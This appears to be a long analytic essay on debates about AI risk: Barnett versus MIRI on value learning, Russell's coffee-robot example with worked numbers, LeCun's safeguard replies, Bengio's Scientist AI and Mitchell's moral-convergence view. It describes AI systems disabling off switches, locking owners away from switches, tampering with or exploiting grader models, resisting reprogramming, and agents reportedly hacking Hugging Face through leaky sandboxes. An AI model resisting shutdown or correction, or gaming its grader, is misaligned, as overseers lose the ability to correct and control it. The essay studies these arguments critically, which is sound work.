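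Soares only partly understood Barnett's argument. He thought that people who can answer ethical questions still can't directly name a goal that would be safe for a superintelligence to maximize. Careful people might manage it indirectly, with a rule such as "do what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly", which Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition. As a partial test, Soares proposed training a model only on text from before 1990, asking it what superintelligent machines should do, and seeing whether it produced a similar idea. He predicted that the next generation of models would not.

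After Barnett explained the distinction, Bensinger said he didn't think MIRI had ever considered such a function an important part of the problem. Barnett replied by quoting the Arbital passage, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. But the function described on Arbital does much more than GPT-4 can. It takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns the true value of that universe "in all its glory", whereas GPT-4 takes a few paragraphs of text and gives roughly the verdict of a reasonable person. One commenter thought much of the disagreement arose because Barnett used "human values" to mean whatever people say when asked, while MIRI used it to mean what they would conclude after ideal reflection.

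Barnett answered that Yudkowsky had himself recommended starting with limited AI systems that carry out particular tasks, and that these wouldn't need the perfect function. He also asked why Soares had explained the problem with a broom that floods a room if it had always required superhuman moral judgment. I find no good reply to this in the thread. Anyone who used the broom to show that specification is hard should count it as good news when a machine would stop once the cauldron was full.

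Language models' grasp of human values is good news to the extent that people can use it. Barnett's supporters can argue that designers no longer have to load a whole morality into a machine, because a short piece of code can tell it to call GPT and ask what's good. A commenter objected that a short piece of code could also dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answered, and that nobody thinks this solves part of the alignment problem. But a language model, unlike a stranger on the telephone, can grade millions of a machine's actions while it is still in training.

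A year later Barnett blamed his own careless wording for the misreadings and restated the point. He wrote that around 2015 many people in AI safety expected designers to give an AI a fixed goal, which it would follow to a literal and disastrous extreme. Instead, language models usually do what their users intend.

This restatement is partly about caring, because it concerns what models *do*. GPT-4 did act on what people wanted much of the time. One of Barnett's critics in the thread agreed that current models care about people's preferences, but wrote that the difficulty was always to make *powerful* systems care robustly. That seems the best version of MIRI's case, though accepting it means dropping the suggestion that GPT-4 merely predicts what people want.

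### Grading one machine with another

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked Barnett whether the idea was to have one model grade outcomes and to train a second model by rewarding it for good grades. Barnett said that this was basically it, with many details to settle, and that he thought the general strategy had a better than even chance of working to his satisfaction. Models can clearly supply the grades, since Anthropic and other developers already train models partly on the judgments of other models.

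It is less clear what the second model would learn from them. Kokotajlo pointed out that it might come to want any of the following:

1. outcomes that the grader rates highly;
2. outcomes that the grader would rate highly if it were working normally;
3. outcomes that are in fact good for people.

A model could learn to want high ratings, or to want the ratings that an untampered grader would give. These goals agree in almost every training example, but only the first gives the model a reason to tamper with the grader. Barnett thought the second goal would be enough. Kokotajlo doubted it, because a grader can be wrong even when nobody has tampered with it. Suppose the model reads a paper containing a harmful passage that the grader, through some quirk, rates very highly. The model then has a reason to produce that passage, although the harm is obvious.

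Better understanding of people doesn't by itself prevent this. It makes "what is good for people" a simpler goal for a system to represent, but it does the same for "what the grader will approve of". As another commenter argued, the intended goal's simplicity matters relative to that of the other goals that would do well in training, given everything the system already knows.

A grader's mistakes also matter more when a system searches harder for high scores, even if the grader is just as accurate. Suppose that one plan in a million is terrible but gets a higher rating than every good plan. A person who picks the best of ten random plans will encounter one of these about once in 100,000 attempts. A machine that compares a billion plans will find about a thousand and choose one of them. These numbers are invented, and real errors don't fall at random, but any search for high scores favors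 plans that the grader overrates.

The 2007 parable includes an example of this. The Outcome Pump has an Emergency Regret Button, and the Pump steers strongly away from any future in which its owner presses the button. After the explosion, the owner reaches for the button, but a flaming beam falls from the sky and crushes the owner first. An unpressed button would have been a fairly good sign that the owner was satisfied if the Pump hadn't been optimizing to keep it unpressed.

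Barnett conceded that a human-level specification might have "weird bugs" when something optimizes it to the extreme, and that people would still need a way to supervise systems more capable than they are. He hoped that millions of human-level AI systems with good values would help people find one. The machine learning researcher David Krueger added that the same system might be safe as a chatbot but not as a robot, because a robot has many more opportunities to exploit small differences between its values and people's. He also noted that engineers can build systems that don't maximize anything.

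I think a language model's judgments are already good enough to use as a target for systems that choose among fairly ordinary options. Whether they would be good enough for a system that searches far more widely depends on whether the model improves as fast as the system it grades, and on whether designers let the system search that widely. GPT-4's good answers to moral questions in 2023 were little evidence about either.

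### The 2025 book

By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares were resting their case mainly on whether AI would care about human values. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, explains that their argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* starts from the opacity of trained networks and relies on the comparison with human evolution, now using a craving for ice cream and Doritos as the example instead of contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training for helpfulness to produce similarly unplanned desires. Specification enters their argument mostly as the gap between what executives imagine they are ordering and what the training rewards. Even if developers closed that gap, the system could still develop other motives.

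Barnett returned to the subject in November 2025 with two colleagues from Mechanize, an AI company, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They quote Yudkowsky and Soares as saying that an AI's friendly words are weak evidence about its motives, because developers kept training it until it produced them. They reply that one could raise the same doubt about anybody. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but the idea isn't plausible without specific evidence of a plot.

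However, people also trust coworkers because they have known many other humans, nearly all of whom share the same basic emotions and none of whom were rewarded in training for seeming kind to a grader. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a trained statement of goodwill shows little, since a model would learn to make it whatever its motives were. A model's behavior across millions of tasks that its developers never scripted is much better evidence, but that evidence is mostly about systems that could not have seized power.

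Barnett and colleagues also criticize the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can only change genes, which don't store what an animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think upbringing is a closer parallel. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will predictably condemn it too. This is a good reason to expect a tighter fit between training and motives than evolution achieved. It doesn't show that the fit will be tight enough, because upbringing works on children who already have human instincts, and some still rebel.

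Barnett and colleagues' charge that the theory can't be falsified is weaker. In the online answers that accompany their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of bad behavior by AI models as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues respond that flattery, cheating and antisemitism are human failings, so the cases support the opposite theory. But if evidence can count against the theory, it can be falsified. The resemblance to human failings also isn't very reassuring when a model's worst behavior resembles Hitler's, though Barnett and colleagues add that such behavior is rare.

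The main remaining disagreement is whether developers can correct a system's motives gradually. Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and that the methods must then work the first time on one that could. Barnett and colleagues answer that there is a long range of power in between. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world, and AI systems at that level would give people time to notice problems and fix them. Kraus also says that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't explain why the break between safe and dangerous systems should be so clean. The book could still be right about a system that concealed its motives through the whole intermediate period. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that AI systems with strange motives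 could be reliable enough, even in situations unlike their training, but it says that relying on such systems to turn down power over humans is extremely dangerous.

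## The claim that machines will have no drives or desires

Some people who say that machines will have no drives mean that machines will lack the instincts evolution gave to animals, such as fear of death and the urge to dominate rivals. Others mean that a machine will have no goals at all and will only compute what its makers programmed it to compute. Still others accept that it will have goals but expect them to be too limited to be worth fighting over, such as bringing someone a cup of coffee. The first position can be true of a machine when the second is false. A chess program, for example, has no fear of death but does steer toward checkmate. Yann LeCun has defended all three positions, sometimes in one discussion.

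### The argument from evolution

In 2019 LeCun, then at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published an essay called *Don't Fear the Terminator* on *Scientific American*'s blog network. They think people expect intelligent machines to seek power because humans descend from violent primates, among whom intelligence helped individuals gain status and have offspring. They argue that intelligence is only a means of pursuing goals and no more creates a wish to dominate than horns do. Even the simplest animals try to survive because natural selection wired that goal into their nervous systems. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to develop a survival instinct, and their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it". Pinker similarly criticizes people for projecting an "alpha-male psychology" onto machines.

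Zador and LeCun support this with examples from other clever animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males often fight over mates. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Zador and LeCun conclude that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

This is a good argument against the idea that intelligence brings a lust for power with it. But the philosophers who worry about AI mostly reject that idea too. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is close to what Zador and LeCun are defending. (Melanie Mitchell, a sceptic like LeCun, holds nearly the opposite view and doubts that intelligence can exist apart from drives.)

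The argument's weak step is the inference from "machines did not evolve" to "machines will not try to survive". Natural selection is one source of survival behavior, but there may be others.

A machine that never evolved could also pick up evolved drives by imitating humans. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, point out that developers train language models to continue text written by humans, who have goals and would rather not die. A prompt can evoke a character with the same traits, and the model then writes what that character would write, including, perhaps, attempts to deceive others to preserve itself. Bengio and colleagues add that some people may deliberately build in a wish to survive, because they want a more human companion or would be happy to see AI replace humanity.

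The best-known reply to Zador and LeCun is the argument for instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on imitation or on anyone's strange intentions. It came up in the first comment when LeCun posted the essay on Facebook.

### Russell's coffee robot

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records a discussion that began with a comment from Elliot Olds. Olds wrote that the people who worry about AI seeking power don't assume it has an instinct to do so. They think power and survival would help with almost any goal. In his example, a machine told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down because that would stop it from making money. Olds added that LeCun had often written about AI risk but never seemed to address this point.

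Stuart Russell then described a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which the current situation and an agent's choice determine the agent's reward and the probabilities of what happens next. The agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human in the model has some chance, "however small", of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell called it "a simple mathematical observation" that the agent will press the button, because pressing it is part of the best way to get the coffee. The agent does this without hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

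In a milder version, the robot can disable its own off switch but can't harm anyone. Suppose that delivering the coffee is worth 1 point, that there is a 10% chance that someone will switch the robot off first, and that disabling the switch loses 0.02 points because it takes time.

- If the robot leaves the switch alone, it expects 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 points.
- If the robot disables the switch, it expects 1 − 0.02 = 0.98 points.

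A robot that picks the action with the highest expected score will disable its off switch. None of the scores represents fear or ambition. The switch is only an obstacle to the robot, as a locked kitchen door would be.

In general, the robot does better by disabling the switch when the chance of a shutdown, multiplied by the value the shutdown would destroy, exceeds the value lost by disabling the switch. Here the two amounts are 0.10 and 0.02. Russell's "however small" is therefore correct only if disabling the switch loses no value. If disabling it loses 0.02 and the chance of a shutdown is 0.01, the robot does better by leaving the switch alone, since 0.99 is more than 0.98.

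### LeCun's answer and the move to safeguards

Yoshua Bengio asked LeCun what he made of Russell's point, and LeCun gave five answers. The first was that the robot's self-preservation would disappear once it had delivered the coffee, and its owner could then turn it off. This is the claim that a machine's goals will be too limited to matter, and it is right about the robot in the example. After the delivery, staying on brings the robot no more reward, while disabling the switch still reduces its reward by 0.02. But until then the robot has a reason to resist being turned off, and many of the jobs people would most like to give machines, such as running a power grid, never end.

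In his next two answers, LeCun moved from the no-drives claim to the designer-competence claim. He wrote that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and "rather incompetent" not to have some way of adding new safeguards when the machine behaved badly. But if a machine needs a safeguard against resisting shutdown, then without one it could have a reason to resist, which was all Russell had set out to show.

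LeCun's last two answers were about defense. He argued that even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, just as a person is vulnerable to a virus, which has no intelligence. He also argued that a second machine, built only to neutralize the dangerous one, would win every time if it had similar computing power, because specialized machines beat general ones. Both answers concern whether people could stop a dangerous machine, and they would matter just as much if it had a strong survival instinct. LeCun said he understood instrumental convergence but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people brilliant enough to build superintelligence gave it "moronic objectives with no safeguards".

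Zador questioned whether switching off the human is the best plan in Russell's example, since people might retaliate or build armed robots to protect themselves. The arithmetic supports this objection if the risk is high enough. If tampering with the switch brought a one-in-five chance that people would destroy the robot before it delivered anything, the robot would expect only 0.8 − 0.02 = 0.78 points from tampering and would leave the switch alone. Zador then said an omnipotent robot would have endless alternatives to killing people, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch.

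Russell called the idea of armed protector robots "frankly terrifying", and joked that the NRA, the American gun lobby, would approve. He wrote that a robot able to stop anyone from ever switching it off, as the force field would allow, is one of the things he and others are trying to avoid. Zador was arguing that the robot wouldn't need to kill anyone, but his robot still had a reason to keep itself on and had found a very effective way to do it.

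LeCun answered that engineers could easily prevent such behavior with "simple terms in the objective". He compared building machines without these terms to building cars without brakes, and asked why anyone would be so stupid. In the coffee example, a simple term works. If engineers subtract 0.5 points for disabling the switch, the expected score is 0.98 − 0.5 = 0.48 points for disabling it and 0.90 for leaving it alone, so the robot leaves it alone. Any penalty above 0.08 would be enough.

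But suppose the robot can also lock the kitchen door so that its owner can't reach the switch, and that doing so loses it 0.03 points. It then gets 0.97 points, which is more than 0.90, and avoids the penalty because it never touched the switch. If the engineers add a penalty for locking doors, the robot may keep its owner away from the switch in another way, such as by sending them to the shop for milk.

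The engineers might try to penalize everything that makes a shutdown less likely. But making the coffee quickly does that too, since it leaves less time for a shutdown, and so does making it so well that the owner is pleased with the robot. The engineers want the robot to do both. To permit them while forbidding the locked door and the errand, they need to specify which ways of staying switched on would be objectionable to people, so they face the specification problem again.

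A penalty that stops a robot with one errand from disabling its off switch can also be too small for a robot with many. Suppose the robot is due to make 100 coffees, and there is a 0.1 chance that someone switches it off for good before the first one. Its expected score is 90 points if it leaves the switch alone. If it disables the switch and takes the penalty of 0.5, its expected score is 100 − 0.02 − 0.5 = 99.48, so it still does better by disabling the switch.

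None of this shows that good safeguards are impossible. Engineers could let the machine learn which actions people object to, and LeCun said later in the thread that objectives should have a trainable part for this purpose. But a safeguard has to cover the options the machine has, and a more capable machine has more of them.

LeCun also argued that instrumental goals influence behavior much more weakly than hardwired ones. His evidence was that solitary animals such as orangutans don't try to dominate each other. But an orangutan that finds its own fruit has little to gain from dominating others, which may be why it doesn't try.

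Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, agreed with LeCun that it would be odd to build a robot able to kill people without giving it priorities, "so it can understand" that coffee isn't worth a human life. Understanding alone would not be enough, but Rossi was asking for priorities that govern what the robot does. She acknowledged that aligning a machine's values with people's was still a research challenge. Richard Mallah, who works on AI safety, replied that an objective would need too many caveats to add them one at a time, and that companies had strong reasons to sell AI before it was safe enough.

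### Facebook's click-through objective

Rossi asked why anyone would build machines that are not aligned with human values. Russell replied, "That's what we are doing, all the time." His examples included social media systems designed to maximize click-through, or how often users click on what they are shown. He said that AI textbooks assume someone has given the machine a fixed and correct objective, and that this whole approach has to change.

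Bengio then tried to sum up the debate, which he thought was mainly about whether people could handle the mismatch between a machine's values and their own. He suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving that problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk to humanity's existence. Zador agreed with much of the summary, including that value alignment was important and not yet solved. By this point the debate had largely moved away from the essay's question of whether machines that never evolved would try to survive.

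LeCun answered that humanity has been correcting misaligned values for millennia, by educating children and making laws for people, companies and governments. Machines should be easier to correct, he argued, because engineers can change their objectives directly. He gave the example of Facebook, which had stopped maximizing click-throughs several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier.

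Russell replied that LeCun's point supported Russell's own argument. Facebook stopped optimizing for click-through because it was the wrong objective, he said, and the company had given that objective to a platform that wasn't very intelligent but was very powerful, since it reached billions of people for hours every day.

Russell's reply is a good answer to the claim LeCun was then defending, that only stupid or incompetent people would give a powerful machine a bad objective without safeguards. LeCun's own employer, Facebook, had plenty of clever engineers and still gave a powerful system an objective that the company later abandoned. But the example doesn't support the coffee argument, because the ranking system did nothing to stop the engineers when they changed its objective. Russell said that nobody can switch the platform off because it belongs to a company that maximizes profit, but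 then the resistance would come from the people who run the company, not from the software.

LeCun thought the Facebook story unremarkable because people had noticed bad side effects and taken measures against them. He suggested both sides might agree that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objective, and must do so when bad effects appear. He suggested they still disagreed about how likely people were to accidentally build a machine that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had a bad and "(somehow) un-modifiable" objective.

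Instrumental convergence could explain LeCun's "somehow". Suppose the coffee robot's owner is thinking of reprogramming it to make tea. The reprogrammed robot would deliver no coffee, so if the robot's current objective counts only coffee, reprogramming is as bad as a shutdown, and the robot has the same reason to prevent both. LeCun's main safeguard was that people could always change the objective, but a machine that competently pursues its present objective may have a reason to stop them.

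LeCun also suggested that if people could build an AI clever enough to foil their attempts to set its objective, they could build an equally clever AI to set it for them. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones. Bengio replied that such judges tend to be biased. If the image-producing network keeps optimizing against a judge that has stopped learning, it ends up producing one kind of output over and over.

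LeCun also wrote that threats to humanity's existence "have to be explicitly designed as such", which is a form of the malice claim. Russell gave climate change as a counterexample. Bengio ended the discussion by warning that as machines and organizations become more powerful, they can more easily exploit a flaw in their objectives, the flaw does more damage, and people have less time to react.

### What the coffee example proves

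The example proves that a machine can have a reason to keep itself on without having a survival instinct, which refutes the inference from "AI did not evolve" to "AI will not try to survive". It doesn't prove that real machines will behave this way, because it assumes particular numbers and a machine that has a fixed objective, knows about the switch, can disable it, and chooses whatever action has the highest expected score.

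Alex Turner was trying to prove theorems about instrumental convergence when the thread appeared in September 2019. He later called the debate "really, really confused", because neither side saw how much the answer depends on the task environment, meaning the actions available to the agent and what they lead to. Small changes to the coffee example show this.

| Situation | Points for leaving the switch alone | Points for disabling it | What the robot does |
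|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.90 | 0.98 | Disables it |
| The chance of a shutdown falls to 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 | Leaves it alone |
| People destroy one tampering robot in five before it delivers | 0.90 | 0.78 | Leaves it alone |
| After a shutdown, the owner restarts the robot and gets a late coffee worth 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.98 | Leaves it alone |
| The robot has 100 coffees to make and pays a penalty of 0.5 for disabling | 90 | 99.48 | Disables it |

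Turner thought the two sides should have picked an environment that resembled the real world, asked what objectives a machine was likely to have in it, and then argued about how likely it was that seeking power would be the best strategy, or that training would teach the machine to seek it. Russell had chosen an environment in which disabling the human was the best strategy. Zador guessed that the situations in which killing everyone was the best plan were "close to a set of measure 0", meaning almost none, but he had not said which situations he was counting or how likely each was.

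Turner's criticism is fair to both sides, but it weakens the sceptics' conclusion more. Russell needed only one environment to refute a general claim that machines have no reason to preserve themselves. Anyone who wants to reassure the public has to address the environments that powerful machines will work in. If these machines have long-running jobs, many ways to act and owners who sometimes want to replace them, the last row of the table is the most relevant.

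The coffee argument is independent of the misunderstanding objection. The robot may understand perfectly that its owner wants coffee, also wants a working off switch, and would be horrified to find it disabled, but its score doesn't depend on what the owner wants or feels. So someone can accept everything Russell said about coffee whether or not they think a superintelligent machine could misread people.

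### Building a machine without goals

People who say that AI has no goals at all often have language models in mind. Edesess (2026), in *Profound confusion vexes AI ‘doomers’*, discusses the Bing chatbot that told the reporter Kevin Roose it was in love with him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. According to Edesess, the chatbot had learned, partly from romance novels, which words tend to follow a question about dark desires. It produced those words because its makers had designed it to, and not out of any secret passion. LeCun also wrote, late in the Facebook thread, that engineers train AI systems on an objective in advance and that the systems then carry out their task without regard to that objective, so they have no way to depart from their original behavior.

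Edesess is probably right about where the declarations of love came from. But the explanation is less comforting when the system can act. If someone connects a text predictor to an email account and it continues a story about a jilted lover, it will send the emails that a jilted lover would send, whether or not it has any feelings. After training chatbots to predict text, developers also reward them for responses that people rate highly, and Bengio and colleagues think this kind of training typically gives a model goals.

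Bengio became far more worried about AI after the 2019 thread. In an April 2026 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he told Robert Wiblin that he had been hiding behind the belief that dangerous machines were very far off, partly because he wanted to feel good about his work. Like some sceptics, he now thinks a machine without goals would be much safer than today's systems, but he thinks engineers would have to build it that way on purpose. His 2025 paper with colleagues proposes a design called Scientist AI, which would explain the world and answer questions about it without trying to change it.

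Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act, and that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control. Their proposed Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and could do little except report probabilities. They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. Software that reads X-rays and has learned only to give accurate probabilities has no preference between "tumor" and "no tumor", but it would have one if its makers counted "tumor" twice as heavily in training.

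The design has two parts. The first generates theories that could explain the available data, and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit the data well. The second combines those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true. The system keeps no memory from one question to the next, so it can't carry out a plan over time. It also distinguishes between whether someone wrote a sentence and whether the sentence is true. If the data include the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", the system should learn that somebody wrote it, and then estimate how likely it is to be true.

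A critic could object that accurate prediction is also a goal, and that a machine with this goal would have a reason to get more computers or to make the world easier to predict. Suppose a system forecasts a run on a bank, depositors read the forecast and withdraw their money, and the bank fails. If engineers then reward the system because its forecast came true, they are training it to cause bank runs.

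*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that engineers should never reward a predictor for the effects of its predictions. They would train it only on a fixed set of past data, and would never choose between versions of it based on what happened after people used its predictions. If a prediction caused a bank to fail, the failure could go into the data for a later predictor as one more event to explain, but no predictor would score better for having caused it.

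Their main theorem puts a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Bengio and colleagues group all the possible predictors by how well they do on the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training begins, and *C* is the most by which training could multiply that share. If, for illustration, *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. They argue that *R* is tiny because a predictor would have to make many coordinated errors to cause a disaster, all of them understating the danger, and that *C* is small because nothing in training rewards those errors.

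The argument about *C* seems the more doubtful of the two. A network might become good at prediction partly by developing goals of its own, and training that favored its predictions would then preserve those goals. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network would have to either distort many predictions about safety, which would hurt its score, or reveal its plans in its explanations. But they admit that the network might have beliefs it could not put into words. The theorem also doesn't cover people who misuse an honest predictor, honest mistakes due to too little data, or the safety of agents that people build on top of the predictor.

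That last gap matters because people want agents. Bengio told Wiblin that the next step in his research is to build one from the predictor by asking it how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal and a safety goal. Suppose someone asks it only which action gives the coffee robot the best chance of delivering the coffee. The correct answer is to disable the off switch, which raises the chance from 0.9 to 1. The predictor has no desire to deliver coffee, but a robot that acted on its answers would behave just like Russell's. The design therefore needs a further check, in which the predictor estimates how likely an action is to cause harm and the system blocks the action if the risk is too high. Here too, people have to say what counts as harm, and whether that includes disabling an off switch.

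In January 2026, Bengio told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year because of this research, which he pursues at LawZero, a nonprofit launched in June 2025. If the research succeeds, it will show that engineers can build a machine without goals if they train it in an unusual way. It would not show that machines in general have no goals, and the leading AI companies are mostly training agents.

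### LeCun's position in 2025 and 2026

LeCun's recent reasons for confidence are mostly not about drives. On *EP20* of the podcast The Information Bottleneck (2025), he said that the plan of reaching superintelligence by training ever larger language models was "never going to work". That is a claim about which machines will become very capable, and it would not be reassuring if another design succeeded.

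LeCun expects another design to succeed eventually. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he says there is "no question" that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. He wants future systems to have a model of the world that predicts the results of their actions. People could then specify a target state, and the system would search for a sequence of actions that leads to it. Russell's coffee robot works this way, so LeCun can't rely on the claim that such machines will have no goals. He relies instead on people choosing the goals. "We will still be their boss", he says, much as a professor directs PhD students who may be cleverer. But careers, consciences and laws restrain students, and engineers would have to give a machine something that restrains it in the same way.

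At an event in Seoul on October 12, 2026, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction (Park 2026, for the Korean news site iNews24). He said that present systems aren't clever enough to control humanity, that progress will be too gradual for an all-powerful AI to appear suddenly, and that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. Jets became safe because engineers studied crashes and changed their designs, so the comparison supports LeCun's optimism only if people can survive and learn from the early failures of AI.

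In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was unworried by this and other recent incidents with rogue AI agents. He said that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed the sandboxes, the closed-off computing environments meant to contain them, which he called "leaky and horribly designed".

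If LeCun is right about this, a task was enough to lead the agents to break into another company's systems, without any survival instinct or lust for power. Russell had argued something close to this in 2019, and LeCun had replied that only incompetent people would build powerful machines without proper safeguards. He now says that one of the world's leading AI companies did roughly that, and that the incidents were "totally preventable".

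## The claim that intelligence leads to morality

LeCun expects superintelligent machines to serve whatever goals people give them. Other sceptics expect such machines to have good goals of their own, simply because they are intelligent. This is the moral convergence claim, and its defenders make three different arguments for it.

Some people think that there are moral truths, that a good enough reasoner will discover them much as it discovers mathematical ones, and that discovering them will move it to act well. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has defended a cautious version of this view. Pinker argues instead that anyone who needs to talk other people out of harming them will have to treat those people's interests as equal to their own. Melanie Mitchell thinks that general intelligence can develop only inside a society, and that a machine growing up in one would absorb its values.

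These arguments can fail separately. If there are no moral truths, for example, Mitchell could still be right, since children pick up their parents' values whether or not those values are true.

### Mitchell's 2019 essay

Mitchell made her case in the New York Times in 2019, in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, an essay largely about Russell's book *Human Compatible*. She begins with machines "misinterpreting human desires", which she calls a frequent trope in science fiction. She then takes Russell's example of a superintelligent climate system that is asked to return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and "believes the solution is to reduce the human population to zero". Mitchell comments that such a machine would lack humanlike common sense. So far she seems to be making the misunderstanding objection, that a machine so clever would know that nobody wanted this.

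Mitchell later writes that people won't be able to simply insert objectives into a generally intelligent machine, because its objectives will develop with the rest of its intelligence, through its life in human society. Mitchell expects common sense and the "values and social judgment without which general intelligence cannot exist" to restrain the machine as it pursues those objectives. This is a prediction about what the machine will care about, and it could be false even if the machine understood people perfectly.

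The two claims are easy to confuse because the term "common sense" covers both. It is common sense that a toddler can fall out of an open window, and it is common sense to close the window. A burglar may know the danger as well as any parent and still leave the window open. Russell's climate machine could know every such fact and still carry out its plan.

In a podcast interview with Harris (2021), *Existential risk from AI*, Mitchell said that the climate machine "wouldn't have any sense that human life is valuable to humans". But a machine could know that human life is valuable *to humans*, which is a fact about humans, without valuing human life.

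### Can intelligence come without values?

Mitchell has an argument for the missing step. In humans, she says, intelligence is closely connected to emotions, desires and a strong sense of selfhood, and much of it evolved so that people could live in groups. She suspects that our supposed weaknesses, such as emotion and bias, help make us generally intelligent. In her December 2022 column for Quanta Magazine, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, she adds that nothing in current psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a pure intelligence that has no goals until someone supplies them.

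Mitchell's essay cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered "perhaps not". Our neurons do elaborate calculations, but we can't use them directly to add up a grocery bill, and a thinking computer might have no better access to its own circuits. Mitchell concludes that people shouldn't imagine a mind with both human generality and a computer's precision. Hofstadter may be right about the circuits, but a language model can write a short program and get the total at once, so the limitation hardly slows it down.

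Mitchell admits that she can't prove her view. Her evidence comes from humans, who all got their intelligence in much the same way, so it can't show which features of human intelligence another kind of mind would need. She told Harris she would wager that a machine could not reach human intelligence without growing up in the human social and cultural world. Language models have since become very capable without anything like a childhood, although they learned from text by people who had one. This partly fits what Mitchell expected, since the models picked up a detailed grasp of human values from human culture. But the same text also contains the values of swindlers and tyrants, and a model trained on it could in principle act on any of them.

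### Sociopaths and badly raised machines

Even an upbringing among people doesn't guarantee good values. Richard Ngo, who works on AI safety, made this point in a comment on *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Eevee🔹, 2021), a summary of Mitchell's paper of the same title. Ngo found it plausible that advanced AI would have emotions, cultural biases, a sense of self and common sense. But he wrote that sociopaths have all of these too, and that nobody would want them to have superhuman intelligence.

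Harris had put a similar objection to Mitchell a few weeks earlier, using Hitler as an example. Mitchell didn't think it was valid. She said that sociopaths are not devoid of emotions or social life, and that they grew up as other people do, but with "some kind of deficit". She agreed that they can be fairly intelligent, function well in society and do great damage.

Her answer shows that a sociopath is a poor model of a machine, but a sociopath is still a counterexample to the claim. Mitchell had argued that the social skills needed for general intelligence bring decent values with them, and a sociopath has the skills without the values, whatever the cause. The differences between sociopaths and machines also seem to count against the claim. If someone with a human brain and a human childhood can end up without decent values, a machine with neither has at least as many ways to do so.

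Harris then asked whether a superintelligent system could be dangerous if people raised it improperly. Mitchell said that this was possible, though she saw it as a very distant risk. On this weaker version of her view, a machine will have decent values if it is raised well. That may be true, but somebody has to know how to raise a machine well, and Harris remarked that raising it improperly might just be another name for aligning it improperly. Mitchell said that the process takes the right kind of architecture and learning environment. She also said that the machine, like a child, would end up with "their own values and their own objectives", but those may not be the ones people wanted it to have.

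Good values don't rule out accidents either. Harris suggested that the real danger was a subtle plan with unforeseen harmful effects, and Mitchell accepted this as a good counter-argument. She gave the example of Bitcoin, whose brilliant inventors wanted to decentralize currency and perhaps never considered how much mining it would harm the environment.

### Mitchell against LeCun

In June 2023, Mitchell and LeCun argued together in Toronto against the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023) contains interviews that all four speakers gave before the debate. In his interview, which The Hub (2023) transcribed, LeCun repeated the no-drives claim and said that people will build superhuman systems to be subservient, with "no desire for domination whatsoever".

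Mitchell's view contradicts this. If desires and a strong sense of selfhood and autonomy are inseparable from general intelligence, nobody can build a generally intelligent machine without them. Such a machine might well want to go on existing, and it is hard to imagine a machine with a strong sense of autonomy being content to be subservient. Eevee🔹 makes the related point that emotions could make a machine more dangerous rather than less. LeCun's view undermines Mitchell's argument just as much. If engineers can choose a machine's goals separately from its intelligence, its intelligence is no reason to expect those goals to be good.

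Both claims could be right about domination, since a machine might have desires and a self but no wish to dominate, roughly like LeCun's orangutans. But the no-drives claim also covers survival, and few creatures with desires and a sense of self are indifferent to their own survival.

People have to make sure a machine ends up with good values whether or not goals are separable from intelligence, though Mitchell and LeCun would go about this differently. A sceptic might argue that engineers can choose safe goals if the two are separable, and that good values will come with the intelligence if they aren't. But the first works only if engineers choose well and the machine adopts what they choose, and the second works only if the machine's upbringing goes well.

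### Pinker's argument from persuasion

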